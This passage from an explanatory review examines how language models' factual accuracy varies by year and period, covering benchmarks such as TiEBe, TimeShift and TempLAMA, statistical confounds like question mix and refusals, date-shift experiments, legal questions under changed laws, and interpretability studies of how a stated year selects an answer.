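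The subject of a question affected accuracy more than its decade did. Models averaged 69% in the history category and 46% in music, and many questions about recent decades concern entertainment or celebrities. Within a single subject, the decade often mattered little. In the two largest categories, films (1,080 questions) and people (1,440 questions), the standard deviation of accuracy across the decades from the 1950s to the 2020s was only 3.7 and 5.0 points, respectively. History questions about these same decades averaged 75%, so recent events weren't hard when they were the kind that history quizzes cover. That average is uncertain, because the history category has only 180 questions in all.

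Scores vary more between decades in some subjects than in others. In the news category, the standard deviation between decades was 14.9 points, so the year may matter more there than for films. But across the whole quiz, older questions seem to be easier mostly because more of them are about wars and kings, which are easier subjects than songs.

### A school examination with newer models

*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest commercial models in these tests. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Polish school-leaving examinations in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question three times. The researchers marked the answers by the official guidelines, and an experienced examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.6%, while human candidates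 averaged 44.1% over the three years.

On the short-answer questions, the models scored close to the maximum on antiquity, but their results diverged on the twentieth century and on the Polish People's Republic, the communist state that lasted until 1989. Trzoss and colleagues show this in a chart without giving figures for each period. The three papers contain 112 short-answer questions across six periods, an average of fewer than 20 per period.

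As with TiEBe, it is hard to separate the effect of time from that of place. All the questions about the People's Republic concern Poland, while none of those about antiquity do, because Poland did not yet exist. Weak knowledge of Poland would therefore look like weak knowledge of the recent past. Almost all the models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 points, although the gap was negligible for the top two.

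The examination also tests more than memory, since the questions come with texts, maps or photographs. The models did worst on a question asking which of two chronicle extracts described later events, scoring on average only a quarter of the marks. Six of the eight models' answers relied on the content of the extracts and ignored who had written them and when. In other replies, models named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order, especially on communist Poland. Trzoss and colleagues call this "temporal disorientation". These errors suggest that even models with very high overall scores can recall a fact and still misplace it in time.

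### The tests side by side

TiEBe and the test based on the Seshat databank both included GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ. GPT-4o's accuracy on TiEBe was roughly level for events from 2015 to 2022, but its score on the Seshat questions fell from 48.9% for 2000–1500 BCE to 39.7% for 1500–2000 CE. The same model can therefore seem to have a strong period or none, depending on the questions and on whether the test covers eight years or several thousand.

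Only the French quiz provides results by decade for the years that ArchivalQA covers. Its averages rise from 49% for the 1980s to 52% for the 2000s, the same direction as in the 2024 study. This three-point rise is only weak support for the 2024 result because the period labels contain errors.

None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows the direction of the effect in each test, with the 2024 study for comparison.

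| Study and test | Models | Periods compared | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues, ArchivalQA and TempLAMA | six, with training data up to 2021–2023 | 1987–2007 and 2010–2020 | 2005–2007; 2015 and 2017 | earlier years; towards 2020 |
| Hauser and colleagues, HiST-LLM | seven, tested in August 2024 | 10,000 BCE–2000 CE | mostly before 3000 BCE | 1500–2000 CE |
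| Almeida and colleagues, TiEBe | nine, tested in April 2025 | 2015–2025 | 2015–2022, roughly level | 2023–2025 |
| Mosolova and Seddah, French quiz | 30 open models, published 2026 | before 1950 to the 2020s | before 1950, then the 1950s | 1980s onwards, roughly level |
| Trzoss and colleagues, Polish examination | eight commercial models, published 2026 | antiquity to the late twentieth century | antiquity | twentieth century, communist Poland |
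| Govindan and colleagues, ChronosAlign | three small open models, published 2026 | 2015–2024 | 2015–2022, fairly level | 2023–2024 |

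## Can accuracy in different years be compared fairly?

A comparison between years is fair only if the questions about each year are equally hard, and few published tests come close to that. If difficulty varies, accuracy can differ between years even when the model knows every year equally well. Researchers can choose similar questions for each year or adjust for differences in difficulty afterwards. They can also give the model an event and ask when it happened.

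### A changed mix and small samples

Suppose a model correctly answers 75% of questions about major events and 30% of questions about minor ones, whatever the year. These figures are close to what text-davinci-003 scored on quiz questions and on newspaper details. If 70% of the questions about 1995 concern major events, the model's accuracy for 1995 is

0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 30% = 61.5%

If only 40% of the questions about 2005 do, its accuracy for 2005 is

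0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 30% = 48%

Accuracy falls by 13.5 points, though the model answers questions about each kind of event as accurately for 2005 as for 1995. A tester who has labelled the questions by kind of event can plot accuracy separately for each kind, or weight the results so that both years have the same mix. With major and minor events weighted equally, accuracy is 52.5% in both years. But weighting can't correct for differences between the questions that the tester hasn't labelled.

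Chance also moves the curve. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 30% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±9 points with 100 questions per year and about ±2.5 points with 1,286, the average for the 2024 study's ArchivalQA curve. The margin for the difference between two years is larger by a factor of √2, so two years on that curve need to differ by more than about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Picking out the best of 21 years requires more caution, because on average about one of them will fall outside its own margin by chance.

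The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. But several ArchivalQA questions can come from one article, and TempLAMA can include questions about the same footballer for 11 consecutive years. A model with no knowledge of the footballer will fail all 11. Statisticians allow for this with clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when a test samples several replies to the same item. If related questions had a similar effect on ArchivalQA, the margin of ±2.5 points would become ±7.5, the same as for a test with 143 unrelated questions per year.

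### Other differences between years

How well known the people and events are probably matters most. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's size and a topic's frequency in training data together explained 60% of the variation in how well 16 models recalled scholarly references. Researchers rarely have the training data, so they use stand-ins for topic frequency. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) applied a similar measure to dated facts, combining 2020 visits to the articles on the two things each fact connects, such as a player and a club. It found that models were more likely to know facts whose articles had more visits.

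Visits in 2020 measure present fame, though. A minister who was often in the newspapers in 1990 may have few readers now, and a test full of such people would make 1990 look like a blind spot. Something similar may explain a result in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from the obscure facts they know. Models were best at recognising institutions and other entities founded between 1900 and 1950, with an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for those founded before 1800 and 0.26 for those founded since 2000. But the oldest had pages in fewer languages of Wikipedia, and the youngest had little coverage yet. The peak may reflect which institutions have been written about rather than what models know about the early twentieth century.

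Facts also change at different rates. Angela Merkel led Germany in every year from 2006 to 2020, while seven different people led Italy. A model can get all the German questions right with one name, but for Italy it has to match names to years. If one year's questions cover more countries like Italy, that year will look harder. TempLAMA partly offsets this by accepting both answers for a year in which the answer changed.

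A third difference is how often the model declines to answer. A model might get 45 of 100 questions about 2015 right, get 45 wrong and decline 10. Of 100 questions about 2023, it might get 30 right, get 20 wrong and decline 50. Its accuracy falls from 45% to 30%, but the share of its answers that are right rises from 50% to 60%, and the number of wrong answers more than halves. Whether 2023 looks like a weak year depends on which figure researchers report, so they should ideally report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

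Refusals can lower accuracy substantially. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on the questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. On the fifth of the test's seven levels of difficulty, the newer model declined 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Sonnet 4 is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge, and most of the gap probably comes from its greater caution. A model that is more cautious about questions on recent years would likewise show a drop in accuracy for those years.

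Some dated questions can also be answered without their date. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) found that when the date was missing, models still answered over half of the questions they had got right with it. If such questions are more common in some years, just as easily guessed questions are more common for the early societies in HiST-LLM, models will score higher on those years.

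Finally, the answer key can be wrong more often for some years than for others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* checked obscure facts from Wikidata against the web and found that about 95% of founding years matched, but only 25% of company headquarters did. Many of the headquarters were out of date. Wikidata still placed Roku, a maker of streaming devices, in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. A model that knows about the move is marked wrong. Errors of this kind can only affect the years after a change.

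### Asking the same questions about every year

A tester can avoid some of these problems by sampling evenly. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) used a sample of 5,000 US Supreme Court cases, balanced by year. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with the same questions about the cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion and whether the Court affirmed the decision under appeal. The models made the most errors on the oldest and newest cases and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice. The sample ended in 2015, years before the models' training data did, so missing data can't explain the errors on the newest cases.

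This is stronger evidence of a real difference between periods than most curves by year. Refusals, which the researchers didn't count as errors, were rare and made little difference. But the cases still differ between periods. The Warren Court decided many famous cases, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, and three of the four models made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth of cases. *Large Legal Fictions* shows the effects of year and prominence in separate charts, so the Warren years may stand out only because their cases are better known. A chart by year for equally prominent cases would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the researchers measured prominence by a case's place in the citation network, and recent cases have had less time to be cited.

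A model's default guesses can also raise its accuracy for a particular period. When asked who wrote an opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story too often, and PaLM 2 named John McLean too often. Both sat on the US Supreme Court in the first half of the nineteenth century. A model that guesses Story by default will get some cases from his time right by luck, but that guess will always be wrong for cases from the 1950s.

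Another check is to compare several models on the same questions. Almeida and colleagues chart the accuracy of all nine models for each country and year in TiEBe. If every model does badly on a year that all of them should cover, the questions may be hard, but if only the models with early cutoffs do badly, their training data is the more likely reason.

### A regression with controls

Logistic regression can adjust for several differences at once. It estimates how each feature of a question changes the odds of a right answer, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A suitable model for dated questions would be

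ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + Y(year) + b₁ × fame + b₂ × duration + b₃ × guessable + F(type of fact) + C(country)

p is the probability that the model answers correctly. "Fame" could be the logarithm of page views, and "duration" the number of years for which the answer held. "Guessable" is 1 if a different model answers the question correctly when the date is removed, and 0 otherwise. F has a separate value for each type of fact, and C has one for each country. To account for refusals, a second regression has to estimate whether the model answers at all.

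Y(year) is a separate number for each year, set to zero for a reference year such as 2010. If Y(2018) is −0.30, the odds of a right answer about 2018 are e^(−0.30) = 0.74 times the odds for a question about 2010 with the same fame, duration and so on. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question about 2010 correctly, it has a 43% chance on a matching question about 2018, and a 10% chance drops to 7.6%.

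Such a result wouldn't prove that the model knows 2018 less well, since Y(2018) also absorbs any other difference between the years that isn't in the formula. Adding a control can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Controlling for page views would do this if models know less about 2018 because people have written less about it, and page views reflect how much people write. Researchers could report the year terms both with and without that control. The terms with it show what fame can't account for, while the terms without it show how much users can rely on the model for a typical question about that year.

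Comparisons between years should also allow the effect of fame to vary between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about little-known entities and 47% of those about the best-known ones, while Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% for both.

A regression on a single model can't separate the effect of a year from the effect of its distance to the training cutoff. For a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023, every question about 2021 is also a question about two years before the cutoff. Researchers can partly solve this by combining models with different cutoffs, since a weakness tied to the cutoff should move with it. This works for a sudden drop in accuracy but not for a steady slope, because in every model an earlier year is also further from the cutoff.

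No published test of dated questions seems to include all these controls. The closest design is in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo programming problems that the competition website Codeforces had published between 2010 and 2023. They then analysed the share of test cases that each model's program passed, controlling for the problem's difficulty and how often its name appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. They allowed the effect of each control to differ before and after the models' cutoff in September 2021.

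For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%, which would lift a pass rate of 50% to 51.1%. For later problems, mentions made no difference (odds ratio 1.000, 95% interval 0.986 to 1.014). GitHub mentions were therefore linked to success only when the model could have trained on them. Comparing pass rates before and after the cutoff couldn't have shown this, because the later problems might just have been harder.

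Roberts and colleagues also tested the models on a second set of problems, from the website Project Euler. Neither model solved any of those published after the cutoff, so the regression had nothing to estimate. Year terms would be almost as uninformative for a model with hardly any right answers.

*Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) uses the calendar year in a regression to explain errors in judging historical texts about the climate. Six models estimated a temperature index from 702 texts. The gap between the estimate and the true value rose by 0.344 points per century for Gemini and by 0.129 for Claude. These slopes hardly changed (0.354 and 0.124) when the researchers removed dates and other signs of the era from the texts, so the models' reading of the date can't be the main cause. The paper's explanation is that models judge every text by present-day conditions. Changes over the centuries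 in how people wrote about the weather might also contribute. A clear effect of the year in a regression therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is responding to the year.

### Fixing the event and asking for its date

In the reverse design, the tester describes an event and the model supplies the date. Wrong answers are then more informative because each error has a size and a direction. A model that dates a 1995 event to 1997 is two years too late, whereas a wrong name given in answer to a question about 1995 may not correspond to any year.

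Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, called TimeShift, in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected over 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024 from news outlets, scientific journals and government websites, and wrote each as a headline of at most 30 words. The events are spread evenly over the years and months, at about three per day. Over 3,700 took place in the United States. Each event also has four paraphrases.

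The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the program puts a date in front of the headline, as in "It is 5 July, 2023. Meta launches Threads", and calculates how probable the model finds the whole text. It works in three steps:

1. It tries different years and picks the one that makes the text most probable. If the year is wrong, it stops.
2. If the year is right, it keeps it and compares the months in the same way.
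3. If the month is also right, it compares the days.

The accuracy for months therefore covers only events with the right year, and the accuracy for days only those with the right year and month. Gemma-2 27B, the best model, chose the right year for 55.16% of events. It then got 42.09% of the months right, and 8.97% of the days. Multiplied together, these figures show that it dated 2.08% of events to the exact day. The worst model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, got 22.07% of the years right. If the program compared only the seven years in the dataset, guessing would score about 14%.

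Base models did better than instruction-trained versions of the same models:

| Model | Right year, base model | Right year, instruction-trained | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 33.4% | 25.9% | 7.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 35.2% | 29.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 48.5% | 46.9% | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 45.5% | 40.1% | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 55.2% | 44.1% | 11.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 48.5% | 46.4% | 2.1 |

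Herel and colleagues suggest that training on instructions weakens a model's memory for dates. The test format may also lower an instruction-trained model's score. The test involves ranking plain texts by probability, which is close to what a base model learns to do. An instruction-trained model has learned to reply to requests, so it might do better if asked for the date directly.

Wording also affects the results. In a trial with three small models, changing only the date format lowered accuracy for years from 31.5% to 26.7%. The paraphrase test measures how often a model that dated the original headline correctly also finds the right year for a reworded version. Reported figures range from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 39% for Gemma-2 27B. But 11% is below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven years, which is odd for events the model had just dated correctly. The figures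 may not measure exactly what the definition says, so it is safer to conclude only that rewording often changes the answer and that larger models are more consistent.

Averaged over all models, accuracy falls for events closer to the training cutoff, which was December 2023 for the Llama models and probably early 2024 at the latest for most of the others. Herel and colleagues show this decline in a chart, without giving figures, and attribute it to the larger amount of settled text about older events. The number of events per year is nearly constant, so a lack of questions can't explain the decline. However, some of the 2024 headlines must describe events that the models could not have read about.

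The scoring could add to the decline too. The probability of the whole text is the probability of the date multiplied by the probability of the headline given that date, or, in logarithms,

ln P(date and headline) = ln P(date) + ln P(headline given date)

In an invented example, a model gives the opening "It is 2019" a log probability of −10 and "It is 2023" −11.5, because 2019 appeared in more of its training texts. The headline fits 2023 better, at −49 compared with −50 for 2019. The totals are −60 for 2019 and −60.5 for 2023, so the program picks 2019. A model that favors older dates would then look weak on recent events even when it links the headline to the right year. Subtracting ln P(date) from each total would remove the older dates' advantage. A table of the wrong years chosen would show how much this advantage matters, but Herel and colleagues report only whether the year was right.

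### Dating events since 1750

The 2025 study by Wallat and colleagues covers a much longer period, 1750 to 2023, and lets the models write out the date. The researchers took events from Wikipedia's pages for those years, removed any description that mentioned a year, and used 3,000 events for each level of precision. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right.

| Model | Year | Month and year | Full date |
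|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9% | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 77.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% |

Two models did better on full dates than on months, although a correct full date includes the correct month. This is probably because of how they wrote their answers. The models used about 20 different date formats, so the researchers had to build their own program to read them.

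The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B identified the right year for 52.8% of the Wikipedia events, with 274 years to choose from, but for only 46.9% of the TimeShift headlines, which span seven years. The different test methods may explain part of this gap. But the events on Wikipedia's year pages are also far better known than the average news story, and this can evidently outweigh the difficulty of choosing from many more years.

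A good score for dating events doesn't guarantee that a model can use the same facts in another form. The models tested lost between 47% and 68% of their correct answers when they had to answer correctly both who or what belonged to a given year and when it happened. Llama 3.1 did no better than chance, at 49.8%, when it had to judge which of two events a century apart came first. Accuracy by year may therefore follow a different curve on a dating test than on ordinary questions that include a date.

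When Llama 3.1 got the year wrong, it often gave one that was too recent, and its worst error was more than 300 years. The range of the test can produce part of this apparent preference for the present. Suppose the events are spread evenly from 1750 to 2023 and a model answers "1990" whenever it doesn't know. That guess is too recent for 240 of the 274 years and too early for only 33, so the model would seem to favor recent dates heavily, mainly because the test covers so few years after 1990. Completely random guesses within the range would tend to date old events too late and recent ones too early. An event from 1800 would be dated too late 81% of the time, and one from 1980 only 16% of the time.

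Some evidence suggests that models guess dates from what is typical. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models reproduce references to scientific papers, they get titles and first authors right more often for papers with more citations, but show no such steady improvement for the year of publication. The paper concludes that the year comes from a general sense of when such papers appeared, not from memory of the particular paper. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* provides evidence against this, since it found that models remember publication years much better than dates that appear only on an institution's own page.

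A fairer test for bias towards the present would count only errors of up to 20 years on events between 1770 and 2003, since dates that far off in either direction still fall within the range. If Llama 3.1's dates were too late clearly more often than too early among these errors, the limits of the range couldn't be the reason.

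## Do models use the year named in the question?

Language models use the year in a question, but it often has too little effect to change their answer. Even a model that ignores the date can appear to have good knowledge of some periods and poor knowledge of others, as the example of Ronaldo's clubs showed. Other mistakes about time produce different patterns of right and wrong answers. Suppose a footballer played for club A from 2010 to 2013, for club B from 2014 to 2017 and for club C from 2018 to 2020, and a test includes a question about his club in each of these 11 years. The table shows four ways a model might answer.

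| Behaviour | 2010–2013 | 2014–2017 | 2018–2020 | Years right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the year correctly | A | B | C | 11 |
| Temporal shift | A, but B for 2013 | B | C | 10 |
| Temporal inertia | A | B | B | 8 |
| Time invariance | B | B | B | 4 |

If the time-invariant model always answered A instead of B, it would do best on questions about 2010 to 2013. Across many footballers, such a model scores highest on the years in which most of its fixed answers were true. If these answers tend to be old, its accuracy falls for years closer to the present.

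### Four kinds of error

For the 2024 study, Wallat and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers, sorted the mistakes about time into four types, and then automatically estimated how often each type occurs.

In a temporal shift, the model gives the answer that was right just before or just after the year in question. Asked which film won seven Oscars in 1994, one model named *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars in 1995, instead of *Schindler's List*. *Forrest Gump* came out in 1994, so the model may have matched the year to the film's release. To count shifts, the researchers used TempLAMA questions whose answers change over time and checked whether the model gave the previous or the next answer.

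Time invariance means that a model gives the same answer whatever year is in the question. Wallat and colleagues attribute it to strong associations between names. When they asked Alpaca-7B who lost the WBA boxing title in March 1995 after refusing to fight Tony Tucker, it incorrectly answered Mike Tyson instead of George Foreman. A single reply can't prove invariance, so they measured the share of TempLAMA relations, such as one player's club, for which a model gave the same output for every year.

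Temporal inertia is the failure of a model's answer to reflect the last change in a subject's history. Alpaca-7B, for example, wrongly said that Tom Brady still played for the Patriots in 2020. "Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models" measured how often models made this error.

The fourth type of failure involves relative dates. When asked "What state did Tuscany join 162 years ago?", text-davinci-003 replied "Unknown", but it answered "Italy" when the question gave the year as 1859. The researchers measured how far performance on ArchivalQA fell when they replaced years with relative dates.

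| Error | What the figure measures | Alpaca-7B | text-davinci-003 | RedPajama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal shift | previous or next answer given, TempLAMA | 5.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Temporal inertia | last change missed, TempLAMA | 12.7% | 18.8% | 9.2% |
| Time invariance | same output for all years, TempLAMA | 21.4% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Relative dates | relative loss of performance, ArchivalQA | 30% | 35% | 11% |

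These figures can't be added to get a total error rate, because the last row measures a loss of performance on a different dataset and the other three types overlap. For example, RedPajama-7B's answer that Ronaldo's club in 2019 was Real Madrid fits all three types, because it names his previous club, misses his last move and is the same answer the model gives for all the other years.

These models could have had high rates of time invariance without knowing any one period well. RedPajama-7B got only 10.6% of TempLAMA questions right on the contains check, so most of its fixed answers must have been wrong for most years. Some of text-davinci-003's fixed answers may have been "Unknown", since it often declined to answer. Others may have been right, because some of the rewritten TempLAMA questions, such as which state Theresa May led, have the same answer in any year. Unless the researchers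 left these questions out of the count, some of the invariance is not an error.

Alpaca-7B's much lower rate is also hard to interpret. It got fewer TempLAMA questions right than text-davinci-003, so when an answer changed with the year, the new answer was often wrong. It also tended to reply in whole sentences. If the count compared complete replies, a sentence that repeated the year would count as a different answer each time, even if it named the same club.

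### What happens when the date is wrong

Wallat and colleagues also took 3,000 ArchivalQA questions that name a year and replaced the year with a random one between 1900 and 2021, but still counted the original answer as correct. Performance fell by 40% for Alpaca-7B and 53% for text-davinci-003. These are relative losses, so a score of 20% would drop to 12% and about 9%, respectively.

A large fall in score is a good result in this experiment because it shows that a model uses the year in the question. For example, a model asked which tournament Paul Haarhuis won in 1932 should object, because he was born in 1966. The prompt told models to answer "Unknown" to nonsensical questions, so a model that always used the year would have lost nearly all its points. Both models used the year to some extent, but they kept about half of their performance without a sensible one.

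The random-year test suggests that text-davinci-003 was more sensitive to dates than Alpaca-7B, while the count of time-invariant answers suggests the opposite. The results may differ partly because a random year is often decades away from the true one, whereas the years in TempLAMA are at most ten apart. A model could notice that 1932 is wrong for a tennis player of the 1990s and still fail to distinguish 2016 from 2019.

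Performance fell less when the error in the year was smaller. When the researchers shifted the year in all 27,000 dated ArchivalQA questions, an error of three years lowered Alpaca-7B's performance by about 10%, and an error of 20 years lowered it by about a third. The model seems to have used the year as an approximate clue for these detailed questions.

In a 2025 follow-up, Wallat and colleagues tested the six models that also dated events since 1750 and found a less regular pattern. Shifting the year by five lowered scores less than shifting it by one or ten. The researchers attribute this to events that repeat, because a wrong year can point to another occurrence with a different right answer. Even a one-year shift could therefore lower scores, since it would turn a question about one annual championship into a question about another. But a five-year shift would do the same, so repetition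 alone doesn't explain why it did less harm. The scores for one and ten years are almost identical for every model, which would be a strange coincidence, so a reporting error is possible. Without a repeat of the experiment, the result is poor evidence that models handle five-year errors especially well.

### Relative dates

To answer a question about "4 years ago", a model has to determine the current year, subtract four and recall the right fact. In the 2024 study, Wallat and colleagues prompted Alpaca-7B and text-davinci-003 for the current year. Both returned 2021, so the researchers rewrote the years in the questions relative to 2021, changing "in 2018" to "3 years ago", for example. Performance fell by 23–30% for Alpaca-7B and 24–35% for text-davinci-003.

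Both models could answer "If today is 2021, what year was 4 years ago?", but they apparently didn't do this calculation when it was only a step towards answering another question. The researchers suggest that training gives models little reason to rely on relative dates, because "two years ago" means 1993 in an article from 1995 and 2013 in one from 2015, and the model usually doesn't know when the article appeared. The phrase still carried some information, since replacing it with a random relative date lowered performance further. But Alpaca-7B did better with no date at all than with a relative one.

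Later models had the same difficulty. In the 2025 tests, each of the six models lost between 28% and 50% of its correct answers when the questions used relative instead of absolute dates. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, answering 26.3% of the questions correctly with an absolute date but only 13.2% correctly with both kinds of date. This count is strict, because any rewording makes a model lose some correct answers, even if the new wording is no harder. Neither study tested a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and such a model could do the subtraction as a separate step.

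Giving the current date in the prompt may solve only part of the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that doing so changed the year a model stated in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%.

### Answers that survive without a date

When Wallat and colleagues (2025) removed the date from the questions, the six models lost 40–49% of their correct answers. The researchers ask how much of the models' performance reflects a usable understanding of facts and their dates, and how much is "statistical parroting".

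A model may still answer correctly after the date is removed from a question, for at least two reasons. The rest of the question may identify the event. Only one champion lost his title for refusing to fight Tony Tucker, so the question can be answered without "March 1995". Or the model may have a default answer that happens to be right for the year in question. If it always names Real Madrid as Ronaldo's club, removing "in 2012" makes no difference. Answering the boxing question without the date still requires knowledge of an event from 1995, whereas always answering Real Madrid doesn't demonstrate any knowledge of 2012 in particular.

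These two cases look the same on a chart of accuracy by year. If a model would give about half of its correct answers even without the date, the chart partly measures how well the model knows events from each period and partly how often its habitual answers happen to be correct. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model can tell one year from the next. To measure that, a tester could restrict the chart to questions that have different answers in different years, and require a model to get at least two of those years right.

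The same models lost between 47% and 68% of their correct answers when they also had to date the fact, for example by giving the year *Schindler's List* won its seven Oscars. Part of this loss may come simply from rewording the question, which also caused errors with dates in the test by Herel and colleagues. Still, a correct answer to a question that names a year is weak evidence that the model knows when something happened.

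### A preference too weak to change the answer

All these tests score a model's final answer. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* measured probabilities instead, which can reveal an effect of the year even when the answer stays the same. Its dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 well-known facts that held for more than three years and were over by 2021. The researchers combined a question about each fact with right and wrong dates. For example, they measured the probability of the answer "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" and after the same question with 1998. A model succeeds in a comparison if it gives the answer a higher probability with the right date, so guessing would succeed half the time.

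The five best of the 18 open models won between 72% and 83% of their comparisons. On average across all the models, the answer was most probable for years in which the fact was true, and gradually became less probable for years further away. Models therefore encode at least roughly when a fact was true.

A model can pass the TimeStress comparison and still have a high rate of time invariance. In an invented example, a model asked for Ronaldo's club in 2012 gives Real Madrid a probability of 60% and Juventus 20%. For 2019, it gives Real Madrid 45% and Juventus 35%. The model passes the comparison because its probabilities shift toward Juventus, the correct club for 2019, but its top answer is Real Madrid in both years.

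The preference for the right date was also unreliable. The most consistent model, the instruction-trained Gemma 2 27B, preferred the right date in every comparison for only 6% of the facts. This standard is strict, since a model with a 97% chance of preferring the right date in each of 100 independent comparisons would do so in all of them only about 5% of the time. The size of the errors is more informative than the 6% figure. Among facts for which a model preferred the right date in at least 95% of comparisons, 28% of the wrong dates it preferred were at least one full period away from the middle of the true one. For Obama's eight-year presidency, that would mean a date before 2005 or after 2020. Someone who knew the fact might be unsure about 2008 or 2017, but not about 1998.

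Adding detail to the date also caused errors. If Obama was president throughout 2011, he was president in May 2011, so a model that handles the year correctly should handle the month too. But in 38% of cases where one of the five best models made no errors on a fact at one level of precision (years, months or days), it made at least one error at another level.

### Old laws and newer models

Legal cases are a more practical test of whether models use dates, because a court usually applies the rule that was in force when the events happened. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on questions about German law whose right answer depends on a version of the law that has since changed. In one, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood sample from a motorist who seems drunk, although a judge is available to decide. The order was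 unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 gave the police this power, so a model that applies the current law gets the case wrong. The question gives the date of the events but doesn't mention that the law has changed.

Another language model graded the replies. The table shows how often it gave full marks for applying the right version of the law, on 113 questions where the answer depends on one provision.

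| Model | From memory | With web search | With the text in force on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.1% | 47.8–55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0% | 62.8% | 68.1–73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.4% | 15.0% | 46.9–47.8% |

The scores from memory are low partly because of the instructions. The prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts provided, though this condition provided none, and to decline if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 questions, DeepSeek V3.2 declined 19 and ChatGPT-5.2 declined one. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.5 still applied the right version in only about 19% of its answers.

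A model could make these errors because it ignores the date, never learned the old wording, or doesn't know which provision applies. The results in the last column don't distinguish between these causes, because a program read the date from the question and retrieved only provisions valid at that time. The improvement shows that models can often apply an old rule once they have its text, but not whether they can match the law to the date themselves.

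Prior and colleagues found that models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for cases after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Models without search showed no significant difference between the two periods. The researchers suggest that search engines favour recent pages and so tend to return the current version of a law.

### How the year selects an answer inside the model

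Experiments on the internal workings of models show how the year can affect an answer. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Through attention, these revisions can draw on information from earlier words only. In the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the representation of "Ronaldo" can therefore include information from "2010", and so can the representation of the last word, "for", which the model uses to predict the next word.

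Niwa and colleagues used a method called attention knockout, which cuts links between words, and showed that the year acts along both of these routes, through the name and directly at the last word. Cutting the link from the year to the verb had little effect.

A knockout can show that a link matters, but not what information it carries. The researchers therefore used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They ran the sentence with 2010 and again with 2020, but in the 2020 run they replaced the representation at the end of Ronaldo's name with the one from the 2010 run. The score for the 2010 answer rose and the score for the 2020 answer fell, while the scores for other years hardly changed. This shows that the representation of the name favoured the club for the year given in the sentence.

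Most of what the year changes is specific to the subject, as if the model were looking up "Ronaldo in 2010" rather than attaching a date to a general idea of Ronaldo. If the year added the same "2010" signal to every name, a signal estimated from other people and organisations should have a similar effect. When the researchers added such a signal instead, it produced at most about a quarter of the effect.

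To test the direct route, the researchers transferred only the information that the last word draws from the year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in score between the two answers. Feed-forward layers process each word's representation separately, after attention has gathered information from other words. When the researchers froze these layers at the last word, almost all of the effect disappeared. The last word therefore picks up the year through attention, and later feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for one club.

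The models used both routes for most questions, but the balance depended on the type of fact. The route through the name contributed 64–75% of the combined effect in the four models for offices that people held, but only 20–46% for sports teams. Researchers don't yet know why the balance differs, but the difference means models may use the date better for some types of fact than for others.

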